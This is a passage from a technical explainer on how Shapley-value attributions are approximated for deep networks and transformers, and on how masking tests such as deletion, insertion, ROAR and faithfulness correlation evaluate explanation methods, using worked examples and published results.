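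For each sample, the method draws a baseline x′ from the data and a position t between 0 and 1, then computes one gradient. Some software calls this GradientSHAP. It estimates an average of Aumann–Shapley values, so more samples do not bring it closer to the ordinary Shapley values. If zero is the only baseline for max(0, 2a − b), the scores are again 2 and −1. Comparing the sum of the scores with the expected total can reveal sampling error, but not the difference between Aumann–Shapley and ordinary Shapley values.

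Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, occlusion and the gradient multiplied by the input all give exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline.

### Averaging over coalitions inside the network

Ancona and colleagues proposed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), which uses the layers differently. It estimates a feature's average marginal contribution at each coalition size without running the individual coalitions, then averages over the sizes.

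Consider one neuron in the first layer, whose sum includes a contribution from every feature that is present. If a random coalition contains k of the N other features, the sum of their contributions has

$$\text{mean}=k\mu,\qquad\text{variance}=k\sigma^2\,\frac{N-k}{N-1}$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the N individual contributions. With many features, the sum is roughly normally distributed. DASP then converts the mean and variance at each layer into a mean and variance for the next, using known formulas for weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling. Doing this with and without the scored feature gives its average marginal contribution for size k.

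For max(0, 2a − b) there is only one other feature, so the variance is zero and DASP gives exactly 1.5 and −0.5. A neuron with three inputs separates the methods. Let f = max(0, 3a + b − 2c), with all features equal to 1 and a zero baseline:

| Method | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 2.33 | 0.83 | −1.17 | 2 |
| Deep SHAP with Rescale; integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
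| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1 | 2 |
| DASP | 2.38 | 0.88 | −1.20 | 2.06 |

DASP comes closest, although three features are far too few for a good normal approximation. It is also the only method in the table whose scores have the wrong sum, so a user who judged the methods by their sums would reject the most accurate approximation.

Ancona and colleagues compared DASP with other methods on three small networks. One predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, so they could compute exact scores for 100 test samples, using 262,144 network runs per sample. The other two classified 200-letter DNA sequences and 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and for these they estimated reference scores with extensive permutation sampling. On all three networks, DASP was more accurate than DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and occlusion. Sampling methods became more accurate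 than DASP only after many more network runs. Comparing against reference scores gives much better evidence about approximation error than hiding high-scoring features, though the largest network tested was a small convolutional one with five trained layers.

If DASP uses every coalition size, it needs N evaluations per feature, or about 615,000 in total for the digits. Using ten sizes reduces the total to 7,840 evaluations, each requiring about as much computation as two ordinary runs. The method also treats the neurons in a layer as independent and needs a mean and variance formula for every operation. Chen and colleagues add that DASP assumes a zero baseline, although it may be possible to adapt it to others.

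Another option is to build Shapley calculations into the network's layers, as Chen and colleagues do in *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021). One forward pass then gives both the prediction and the scores, and training can penalise undesirable explanations. Each hidden node takes only about two to four inputs to keep the computation manageable. Versions with a single hidden layer give exact scores but predict less accurately than other deep models, while deeper versions give biased scores because they too work layer by layer.

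### Attention and normalisation layers

Most of these backward rules suit networks made of weighted sums and single-input activation functions. Transformers also multiply attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input.

Shapley values are easy to compute for a single product. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. The product rises by 1, of which the Shapley value credits 0.4 to the weight and 0.6 to the value. Passing the 0.4 credited to the weight back through the softmax to the tokens is harder. Raising one token's raw score lowers the weights of all the others, so each token's effect depends on the rest, and the sorting method for max pooling doesn't apply.

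Layer normalisation, which transformers use throughout, causes a different problem. It subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. The numbers (3, 1), (1.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.1) all become (1, −1). Along a line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output therefore changes only at the very start, where a small constant in the formula prevents division by zero. The gradient is almost zero everywhere else, so averaging it at ten evenly spaced points would miss nearly the whole change. Real transformers add position information and bypass connections, which usually weaken the effect.

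Ali and colleagues (2022) proposed treating the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants during the backward pass. This preserves the total credit, but inputs get no credit for changing those quantities. If the word "not" affects a prediction mainly by redirecting attention, this rule could miss much of its influence.

### A network that learns to produce the scores

*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) observes that methods tied to particular architectures need careful design, and sometimes special modules or training. A trained explainer avoids this because it learns only from the outputs of v. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, introduced an explainer that takes an input x and returns a score for every feature and every class y. It learns by minimising

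$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Bigr]^2$$

where θ stands for the explainer's parameters. The coalition S is random, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. This is Kernel SHAP's regression, except that one network learns the answers for all inputs instead of solving a new regression for each. The training data need no Shapley values because those values already minimise the error, provided that the scores have the right sum.

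To satisfy this efficiency constraint, the explainer corrects its raw scores by spreading the missing amount equally:

$$\hat\phi_i\leftarrow\hat\phi_i+\frac{1}{d}\Bigl[v(N)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\hat\phi_j\Bigr]$$

Suppose an untrained explainer gives the words in "not very good" raw scores of −1, 0 and 1.5. These sum to 0.5 instead of −1, so the correction subtracts 0.5 from each, leaving −1.5, −0.5 and 1. Training might sample the coalition "very good", for which the model's output is 3. The corrected scores for "very" and "good" add up to a prediction of 0.5, so the error is 2.5. For the complement, "not", the output is 0 and the prediction is −1.5. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when "not" scores −2, so training on this pair moves the score for "not" towards its exact value.

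Without the correction, the best scores for this phrase would be −1.4, 1.1 and 1.1. Each is 0.6 higher than the Shapley value, so the order is the same but the sum is wrong. The difference is always the same for every feature because the kernel treats them all alike. This helps explain why Jethani and colleagues could leave out the correction in their image experiments and still get good rankings, although those scores can't be read as parts of a total.

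On three tabular datasets, where Kernel SHAP could be run to convergence to give reference scores, one pass of FastSHAP was as accurate as 1,200 to 2,000 runs of Kernel SHAP. The best sampling method, which used each order forwards and backwards, needed 200 to 500 runs to match it. FastSHAP also kept its advantage on a fourth dataset under all three removal rules tested: a surrogate, marginal sampling and a fixed baseline.

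For images, they divided each picture into 14 × 14 blocks and adapted an existing network to output the scores. After about two and a half hours of training, FastSHAP explained 1,000 ImageNette photographs in 2.4 seconds, while Kernel SHAP took almost ten hours on the same surrogate. They had no reference scores for the images, so these timings do not compare the methods at equal accuracy.

### ViT Shapley and its error bound

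Covert and colleagues applied the same loss to vision transformers in a method called ViT Shapley. Their explainer is also a vision transformer, and a surrogate that uses attention masking provides v. The explainer starts from the fine-tuned classifier's weights, since the features that help a network recognise an object should also help it locate the evidence. Training it from scratch gave worse results. An additional attention layer and three fully connected layers turn each patch's representation into one score per class.

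They also proved how the training loss limits the error in the scores:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\hat\phi-\phi\bigr\|_2\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(L-L^*)}$$

The left side is the average distance between the estimated and exact scores, taking all the features together. L* is the loss that the exact Shapley values would achieve, and H is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). H is about 5.85 for 196 patches, so the bound grows very slowly with the number of features.

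L* is usually above zero, because an additive explanation cannot reproduce the effects of interactions. For "not very good", the exact scores have a loss of 13/6, or about 2.17, while the half-trained scores of −1.5, −0.5 and 1 have a loss of 2.67, which is 0.5 higher. With H = 1.5, the bound is √(2 × 1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.22, which equals the actual distance between the two sets of scores.

This agreement is expected. For a single input, the squared distance always equals 2H times the excess loss if both sets of scores have the same sum, because the kernel then weights errors equally in every direction. The bound is loose only when the error varies between inputs. If the average excess loss were 0.0001 for 196 patches, the average distance would be at most 0.034, or about 0.0024 per patch if the errors were evenly spread.

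L* is usually unknown, however, so the loss alone cannot show how accurate an explainer is. Covert and colleagues recommend using the loss to compare explainers, which works because L* is the same for all of them.

The ViT Shapley paper measured accuracy directly by comparing the method's scores with those from Kernel SHAP, run to convergence on 100 ImageNette photographs. Even with paired sampling, convergence took 300,000 to 1.2 million model runs per image, or between 30 minutes and two hours. ViT Shapley's single pass was about as accurate as plain Kernel SHAP with 120,000 model runs, or paired Kernel SHAP with 40,000. Its scores correlated with the converged ones at nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 on average for the other classes.

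A correlation of 0.8 is impressive for a 10-millisecond calculation, but many individual patches could still have the wrong score. The comparison reflects Kernel SHAP's slow convergence as much as the explainer's accuracy. Covert and colleagues did not compare ViT Shapley with newer estimators such as OddSHAP or RegressionMSR, which might match it with far fewer runs than Kernel SHAP.

### When training is worthwhile

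Training the ViT Shapley explainer on two graphics cards took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for the MURA X-rays. The ImageNette training required about 30 million evaluations of v (100 passes through 9,469 images, with 32 coalitions each). At the speed of the converged runs, paired Kernel SHAP takes about four minutes to do 40,000 runs for one image, so it could explain about 285 images in 19 hours. With a better sampling method, it could explain more. Training makes sense for explaining a whole dataset, or when each explanation has to be ready almost immediately, but not for investigating a handful of errors.

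Gradient methods also take longer as the number of classes grows, because they need a separate calculation for each class, while ViT Shapley returns the scores for all classes in one pass. With ten gradient samples, integrated gradients took 1.2 seconds for the ten classes of ImageNette and 5 seconds for the 37 pet breeds. ViT Shapley took about 0.01 seconds in both cases. However, ViT Shapley covers only the classes it learned, and if a developer adds a class or retrains the classifier, the explainer needs further training to match the new model.

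The explainer may also be unreliable on data unlike its training images. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the explanations could get worse even though the classifier still works. The error bound does not rule this out, because it covers only the average error over the distribution the training data came from. Jethani and colleagues found that FastSHAP still beat most other methods in masking tests when they trained it on a quarter of the ImageNette images, but that experiment reduced the amount of training data without testing FastSHAP on a different kind of data.

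Even on data similar to its training data, an explainer with a low average error can be far off on a single image. If the average distance from the exact scores is 0.05, as many as one image in ten could have a distance of 0.5. Checking the sum of the scores won't identify these images, because the correction makes the sum right whatever the explainer returns.

An important explanation can be checked against a separate sampling estimate. With permutation sampling, this check takes as many model runs as estimating the scores from scratch, even if it starts from the explainer's scores. An additive explanation assigns a feature the same contribution in every order, so subtracting that contribution doesn't change the random variation in the sampled marginal contributions.

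### Later explainers

Several later methods reduce the computation needed for training or change what the explainer learns from. Covert and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network can learn from noisy, quickly computed estimates of the Shapley values for each training input. If the noise averages to zero, a network that minimises squared error learns to output the underlying values, just as a fitted curve passes through the middle of scattered points. The explainer can therefore be trained on rough estimates for many inputs, each made from a few model runs, instead of precise scores for a small number of inputs.

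AutoGnothi, which Shaobo Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, attaches a small side network to the model and leaves the model's own parameters and predictions unchanged. The side network reuses the model's internal representations to produce learned approximations of the Shapley values, so training it takes less memory than training a second full transformer. Wang and colleagues tested it on image and text classifiers and reported explanations similar in quality to those from full fine-tuning.

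ViaSHAP, published in 2025 by Amr Alkhatib and colleagues, removes the separate predictor. Its network outputs one score per feature and sums the scores to make its prediction. Training combines a prediction loss with a Shapley loss like FastSHAP's. The scores equal the network's Shapley values only if training on the Shapley loss succeeds. Alkhatib and colleagues reported more accurate scores than FastSHAP on tabular data and images. Because the explanation is part of the model, ViaSHAP can't explain an already trained network.

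For text, Chenghao Yang and colleagues trained an explainer in 2023 on reviews and other documents whose Shapley values they had already computed with many model runs. They reported speedups of up to 60 times over traditional estimators on two classification tasks. Explaining a chatbot's replies is harder than explaining a choice from a fixed list of classes, because an explainer that outputs one column of scores per class has no column for a newly written sentence. The explainer would need to take the reply as an input along with the prompt, and to learn from a much wider range of examples.

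## How Shapley scores differ from occlusion, and what masking tests measure

Sampling estimators, hierarchies and trained explainers all approximate the Shapley value. Occlusion is simpler and needs no sampling, but its scores often differ from Shapley values. Researchers usually compare explanation methods with masking tests, which hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes. However, each test favours a particular kind of score.

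### The whole of an interaction or an equal share

Removing a feature from the full input destroys every interaction it belongs to. Its occlusion score oᵢ is therefore the sum of those interactions, while its Shapley value includes only an equal share of each:

$$o_i=\sum_{T\ni i}I(T),\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{|T|},\qquad o_i-\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{|T|}\Bigr)I(T)$$

For "not very good", the scores are made up as follows:

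| Word | Effect on its own | Interactions it belongs to | Occlusion | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| very | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| good | +2 | −4 and +1 | −1 | +0.5 |

"Good" has opposite signs under the two methods because occlusion assigns it the full −4 interaction, which outweighs its own +2, while the Shapley value assigns it only half. Occlusion counts each interaction once for every feature in it, so its scores do not sum to the output.

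Duplicate cues have the opposite effect. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "boring", and either word is enough to raise a classifier's "negative" score from 0 to 1. Each word's own term is 1, and their interaction term is −1 because the second word adds nothing. Occlusion gives each word 1 − 1 = 0, and the Shapley value gives each 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. With ten such words, occlusion still gives each 0, and the Shapley value gives each 1/10.

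Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) point out in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that occlusion uses only one of the marginal contributions in the Shapley average, the one where the feature is added last. Another method, ArchAttribute, uses the contribution where the feature is added first. If no interaction involves more than two features, the Shapley value is the mean of these two contributions. The word "good" contributes 2 when it is added first and −1 when it is added last, so the mean is 0.5.

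Occlusion measures how much the model's output changes when one feature is removed from the input, so it suits an editor who can delete only one word from "not very good." Shapley values divide the difference in output between the full and empty inputs among the features, counting each feature's effect when added to every subset of the others. This suits a reader who wants a list of the evidence, including evidence that the text repeats.

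Shapley and occlusion scores can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two disagreeing methods is correct is "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This reasoning applies only to exact scores, since a poor estimate of a Shapley value is still wrong. A large gap between the two scores shows that a feature's effect depends on its context, but a small gap proves little because interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

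### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion tests as an alternative to comparing heat maps with human-drawn outlines of objects. That comparison penalises an explanation for highlighting the background, such as the road beneath a car, even when the model relied on it.

Let Πₖ be the k features with the highest scores. The deletion test removes features in order of score, and the insertion test adds them to an empty input in the same order:

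$$\text{Deletion}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}v(N\setminus\Pi_k),\qquad \text{Insertion}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}v(\Pi_k)$$

Here v is usually the probability of the predicted class. Low deletion scores and high insertion scores are better. Both scores depend only on how an explanation ranks the features, so two explanations with very different attribution values can get the same scores.

Neither Shapley values nor occlusion scores always give the best order. Suppose patches a and b each show half of a dog's head and together add 2 to the output, but only when both are visible. Patch c shows a collar and adds 1.5 on its own. The Shapley values for a, b and c are 1, 1 and 1.5, and the occlusion scores are 2, 2 and 1.5.

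| Order | Outputs during deletion | Sum | Outputs during insertion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b (Shapley) | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 | 6.5 |
| a, b, c (occlusion) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 3 | 0, 2, 3.5 | 5.5 |
| a, c, b | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0, 1.5, 3.5 | 5 |

Occlusion measures how much the score drops when each feature is removed alone, so the first deletion in its order always causes the largest possible drop. But once a is gone, removing b has no further effect, and the occlusion order removes b second. The best deletion order removes one half of the head and then the collar. That order is the worst of the three for insertion, where the Shapley order is best, so no single ranking can be best on both tests for this input.

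Recomputing the occlusion scores after each deletion would find the best order here, but this method fails when cues are duplicated. If either a or b is enough for an output of 1 and c adds 0.1, the method deletes c first, because removing a or b alone changes nothing. The outputs are then 1, 1 and 0, whereas deleting a and b first gives 1.1, 0.1 and 0.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing the results of such tests with those of a random order and of the best order that a search can find. In the dog example, a random order has an average deletion sum of 2.17 and the best order has 1.5. The Shapley order's sum of 2 is a quarter of the way from random to best, and the occlusion order's sum of 3 is worse than random. For 16 features, the 65,536 outputs used to compute exact Shapley values are also enough to find the best order exactly.

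### Tests of the numbers

Correlation tests use the scores themselves. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define a property called sensitivity-n. Scores have it if, for every set R of exactly n features,

$$\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus R)$$

Occlusion satisfies this condition for n = 1 by construction, and Shapley values satisfy it for n = d, where the condition is the efficiency property. Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion and the gradient-based methods they study satisfy it for every n only if the model behaves linearly. The same is true of any scores, because the case n = 1 forces them to equal the occlusion scores, which add up correctly for every larger set only when there are no interactions.

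Since exact equality is too much to ask, the practical test draws 100 random sets of each size and reports the correlation between the two sides. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness correlation in nearly the same way:

$$\operatorname{corr}_{R}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i,\;v(N)-v(N\setminus R)\Bigr)$$

They also fix the size of R, and replace the removed features with a baseline. Covert and colleagues instead pool sets of all sizes, so papers can report different quantities under the same name. For "not very good", the choice decides which method does better:

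| Words removed | Change in output | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| very | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| good | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| not, very | −3 | −1.5 | −3 |
| not, good | −1 | −1.5 | −5 |
| very, good | −1 | +1 | 0 |

For single words, the correlation is 1 for occlusion and 0.92 for the Shapley values. For pairs, it falls to 0.11 for occlusion and 0.50 for the Shapley values. Over all eight sets, including the empty set and the whole phrase, it is 0.64 for occlusion and 0.72 for the Shapley values.

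Shapley values are the best weighted additive fit to the outputs over all coalitions, so a high faithfulness correlation partly follows from their definition. The scores with the highest possible correlation are the coefficients of an ordinary regression on the sets that the test draws. If the test draws every coalition equally often, these coefficients are the Banzhaf values. For this phrase, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal, so no other scores can exceed the Shapley values' correlation of 0.72. On another network, 0.72 might be well below the maximum, and the correlation alone does not show how close it is.

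The test is more informative about estimated Shapley values than about exact ones. Exact values get a low correlation only if the network is far from additive or the test weights coalitions very differently from the Shapley formula, but a trained explainer can also get a low correlation because its estimates are bad. The correlation still misses some errors, since it stays the same if every score is multiplied by ten or, when all the sets have the same size, if a constant is added to each score.

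### Conflicts between the tests

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepFaith* that one set of scores can be optimal for four correlation tests and six ranking tests, including deletion and insertion. Their theorem assumes that some set of scores achieves the highest correlation on every possible collection of feature sets. The proof then requires that a larger total score always goes with a larger change in output.

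The dog example shows that such scores don't always exist. Removing b changes the output by 2 and removing c changes it by 1.5, so b must score higher than c. But removing a and c together changes the output by 3.5, while removing a and b changes it by only 2, so c must score higher than b. The theorem is valid, but its assumption fails on a network with an ordinary interaction between two features.

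Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three other common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the selected features, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those features, and lower is better. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output the scores predict and the actual change.

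Comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict if an explanation of the dog image may select only one patch. Removing patch a lowers the output by 2 and removing patch c lowers it by 1.5, so comprehensiveness favours a, which also has the higher occlusion score. Keeping only a gives an output of 0 and keeping only c gives 1.5, so sufficiency favours c, which has the higher Shapley value.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete specification, because an evaluator still has to choose which inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the explanation's purpose must justify these choices. In the United States, for example, a lender that rejects an applicant must state the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine one bank's proposed procedure, which ranks fixed-length lists by their average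 Shapley contribution, and find that the legal setting supports some of the choices behind it and leaves others open.

### Masked inputs unlike the training data

When the output falls during a deletion test, the network may have lost important evidence, or the masked image may be unlike those it was trained on. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates the problem by testing random noise alongside real explanations. Deleting random pixels leaves isolated holes across the image that can disrupt the network's output even where the pixels carry little information.

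The fill can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval region on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to a classifier, so they start insertion from a blurred image. They use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region. Each choice is sensible for its own test, but the two tests then use different value functions, and one set of Shapley values cannot match both.

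*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts near the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline. It adds that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours more spread-out ones. However, both tests average the model's outputs over the whole range from the full image to a blank one, so a deletion score also includes many outputs for nearly blank images.

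A stronger reply is to run the test on a network trained to handle missing patches. Covert and colleagues used their fine-tuned classifier and a separate evaluator trained on partial images. These networks have seen such inputs in training, but the result, like any surrogate's scores, does not describe the original network. Another option is to train a network on images with one random patch missing and test only single deletions. But the correct answer to that test is the occlusion score, so it is not a fair test of Shapley values.

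### Removal with retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with unfamiliar inputs by training new networks:

1. Score the features of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring fraction of each image with a fill.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with larger fractions.

According to *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), accuracy should drop quickly when the features an explanation ranks highest are masked, if those features are the most influential. When a new network is trained on masked images, the drop can no longer be explained by the images being unfamiliar.

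But ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which can differ from what the original network used. Suppose every photograph of a boat also shows water, and the original network uses only the hull. An explanation that highlights only the hull is then correct. When ROAR removes the hull and trains a new network, that network can learn to recognise boats by the water, so accuracy stays high and the explanation scores poorly. An explanation that highlights both the hull and the water would score better, even though the original network did not use the water.

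The masks can also reveal the correct class. If an explanation highlights exactly the outline of a dog, removing those pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the new network can learn that such a hole means "dog". ROAR then gives the explanation a worse score because it is precise.

Covert and colleagues saw signs of this on vision transformers. Under ROAR, several simpler methods beat their trained Shapley explainer when the important patches were removed. They then retrained without positional embeddings, which encode each patch's position, so that the network could no longer detect the shape of the removed region. Removing the patches their explainer ranked as most important now caused the fastest drop in accuracy when few patches were missing. This supports the leakage explanation but does not prove it, because without positions the network also has less information about the visible part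 of the image.

### Sharing a removal rule

Shapley values and occlusion scores are both computed from masked inputs, so a test that fills the masked parts in the same way may favour them over methods that never used that fill. Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage by computing Shapley values with several fills and testing each set under every fill. Under three of the four test fills, the Shapley values computed with the same fill did best on their main measure. Under the fourth, another set did better by a negligible amount.

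The matching fill did not account for the Shapley values' whole lead. With 25 image regions and a fill that extends the surrounding colours, Shapley values computed with the matching fill scored 0.47. Those computed with a mismatched fill scored at least 0.40, compared with 0.33 for occlusion with the matching fill and 0.35 for layer-wise relevance propagation, the best of the gradient and backward methods.

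Whether it is unfair to test every method with the same masking rule depends on the purpose of the comparison. A user who has good reason to study the effect of replacing inputs with padding should test with padding, and the test then measures how well each method's scores capture that effect. The result is a poor basis for calling one method better in general, because a method with a different baseline estimates a different effect.

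### Rankings that change with the fill

Blücher and colleagues also examined how much a ranking of methods depends on the details of the test. They created 40 versions of the test by combining five fills, four region counts and two ResNet-50 networks. In each version, they ranked six gradient or backward methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. With patches from training images as the fill, integrated gradients came first among three methods in one direction and last in the other. Generated fill reversed these two results. A researcher could therefore promote almost any method by choosing a suitable test.

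They explain this using R, the average probability that the network gives to the original class as regions are removed in random order. R depends most on the fill that replaces the regions, then on the number of regions. If R is low, the network soon fails to recognise the image whichever regions are removed first. Removing the most important regions first can lower the curve by at most R, and removing the least important first can raise it by at most 1 − R. Each test therefore separates the methods well only with some fills.

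Blücher and colleagues treat a high R as a sign that masked inputs are reliable. This is reasonable when the fill leaves the visible evidence undisturbed, but a fill can also raise R by revealing what it replaced. They note that regions that follow an object's outline may leak information this way.

To make the result depend less on the fill, they subtract the curve for removing the most important regions first from the curve for removing the least important first. With a single fill, the second curve is the insertion curve read backwards, so the new measure, called symmetric relevance gain, is

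$$\text{SRG}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\bigl[v(\Pi_k)-v(N\setminus\Pi_k)\bigr]$$

A random order scores zero on average, and R cancels out. The 40 versions now gave only seven different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of one method's score across the versions fell from more than 0.01 to 0.0005.

SRG is consistent but not neutral, because each term in its sum is twice the odd part of v, which also determines the Shapley values. If no interaction involves more than two features, the odd part is additive, and sorting the features by their exact Shapley values gives the highest possible SRG. In the dog example, the sum before dividing by d is +1 for the Shapley order, −1 for the occlusion order and 0 for the best deletion order (a, c, b).

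The match is looser in practice because Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values for the log-probability and tested them on the probability, and because real networks have larger interactions. But when the test uses the same fill and nearly the same output scale as the Shapley values, part of their lead on this measure comes from the design of the test, much as it does with faithfulness correlation.

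## What masking tests found on deep text and image networks

Researchers have run masking tests on deep networks since the first SHAP paper. Most of these tests score estimated Shapley values, often computed from very few model runs, so a poor result can come from errors in the estimate.

### Early tests on digits, reviews and news

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper included a test on a convolutional network for handwritten digits (MNIST). For each method, they masked the 20 percent of pixels whose removal would, according to that method, do most to turn an 8 into a 3, and measured the change in log-odds over 20 images. Kernel SHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples. Methods closer to the Shapley values produced larger changes, but the test was little more than a demonstration because it used one small network and didn't include occlusion scores.

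Chen, Song and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2018. They allowed each method four model runs per word and replaced missing words with padding. They then masked the highest-scoring words and measured the average drop in the predicted class's log-odds across 1,000 test texts.

| Texts | Network | Average words | Runs per text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | word-level convolutional network | 326 | about 1,300 | L-Shapley best; LIME, Kernel SHAP and C-Shapley slightly behind |
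| AG News articles | character-level convolutional network | 43 | about 170 | L-Shapley and C-Shapley both ahead of the rest |
| Yahoo! Answers questions | LSTM | 108 | about 430 | C-Shapley far ahead, followed by LIME |

The image tests used two small datasets, one of the digits 3 and 8 and one of deer and horses from CIFAR-10. Each pixel was a feature, again with four runs per feature, and the average pixel value replaced masked pixels. C-Shapley did better than Kernel SHAP, permutation sampling and plain gradients on both datasets. The tests left out L-Shapley because it would have needed nearly 16,000 runs per image. For two digits that the network had misclassified, C-Shapley gave the highest scores to pixels that could form the wrong digit.

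C-Shapley's large lead on Yahoo! Answers is surprising because its regression relies mainly on single words. L-Shapley may have done badly there because the LSTM uses longer phrases, but C-Shapley's success may have more to do with the task of assigning each question to one of ten topics. A word such as "football" may identify the topic by itself, so its score in isolation could be a good guide to the effect of masking it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the network, the task and the length of the texts all change together.

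### Why a better masking score is not a smaller error

These results don't show that L-Shapley and C-Shapley are closer to the exact Shapley values than Kernel SHAP, as the phrase "not very good" illustrates. The classifier predicts "negative" with log-odds of 1, so we explain that class, which reverses the sign of every score in the earlier tables. The third row uses the unlucky Kernel SHAP sample from earlier, which contained only "not" and "good" besides the empty and full inputs.

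| Scores for "negative" | not | very | good | First word masked | Log-odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | not | −3 |
| L-Shapley, one neighbour | 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 | not | −3 |
| Kernel SHAP, two coalitions | 0 | 3 | −2 | very | 2 |

Two of L-Shapley's three scores are wrong by 2, but it does as well as the exact values here because the test uses only the order of the scores, and "not" happens to come first in both rows. L-Shapley easily beats Kernel SHAP because Kernel SHAP had a bad sample.

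Bad samples are likely with four runs per feature. If permutation sampling treats each feature separately, each marginal contribution takes two runs, so four runs give two contributions per word. The contributions of "not" are either 0 or 4 in size, and the average of two randomly sampled contributions has a standard error of about 1.4. C-Shapley and L-Shapley have no sampling noise, which helps in a ranking test even if their scores are biased.

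The 2018 results are therefore good evidence that local methods find influential words with little computation. To measure how close the scores are to Shapley values, researchers could use texts short enough for exact computation, as Fumagalli and colleagues later did with 14-token reviews.

### Vision transformers

Covert and colleagues tested their trained explainer, ViT Shapley, against ten other methods on vision transformers. They averaged results over 1,000 random test images from ImageNette and 1,000 test X-rays from MURA that were classified as abnormal. They removed patches by masking attention in the classifier they had fine-tuned to handle missing patches. The table gives the average probability of the true class, so higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

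| Method | ImageNette, insertion | ImageNette, deletion | MURA, insertion | MURA, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Plain gradients | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.537 |
| Occlusion | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.813 |
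| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

(RISE scores a region by the average output over random masks that leave it visible, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.)

ViT Shapley has the best score in every column, and its lead is much larger for deletion than for insertion. Insertion leaves little room for improvement because even a random order scores 0.951 on ImageNette, where the objects are large and the network recognises them from a small part of the image.

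Large objects also explain why occlusion barely beats a random order in the deletion test on ImageNette. One patch covers about half a percent of the image. If many patches show the same dog, they are duplicate cues, and removing any one of them hardly changes the output. The occlusion scores are then all close to zero, and their order depends on tiny differences. On the X-rays, where the evidence for an abnormality may be confined to a few patches, occlusion does noticeably better than random.

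#### Faithfulness correlation

Covert and colleagues also measured faithfulness correlation, pooling coalitions of every size. For the true class, ViT Shapley is only just ahead, but it is far ahead for the other nine classes in ImageNette:

| Method | True class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.711 | 0.672 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.705 | −0.680 |
| RISE | 0.704 | −0.681 |
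| SmoothGrad | 0.703 | −0.683 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.403 | 0.294 |
| Occlusion | 0.140 | −0.017 |

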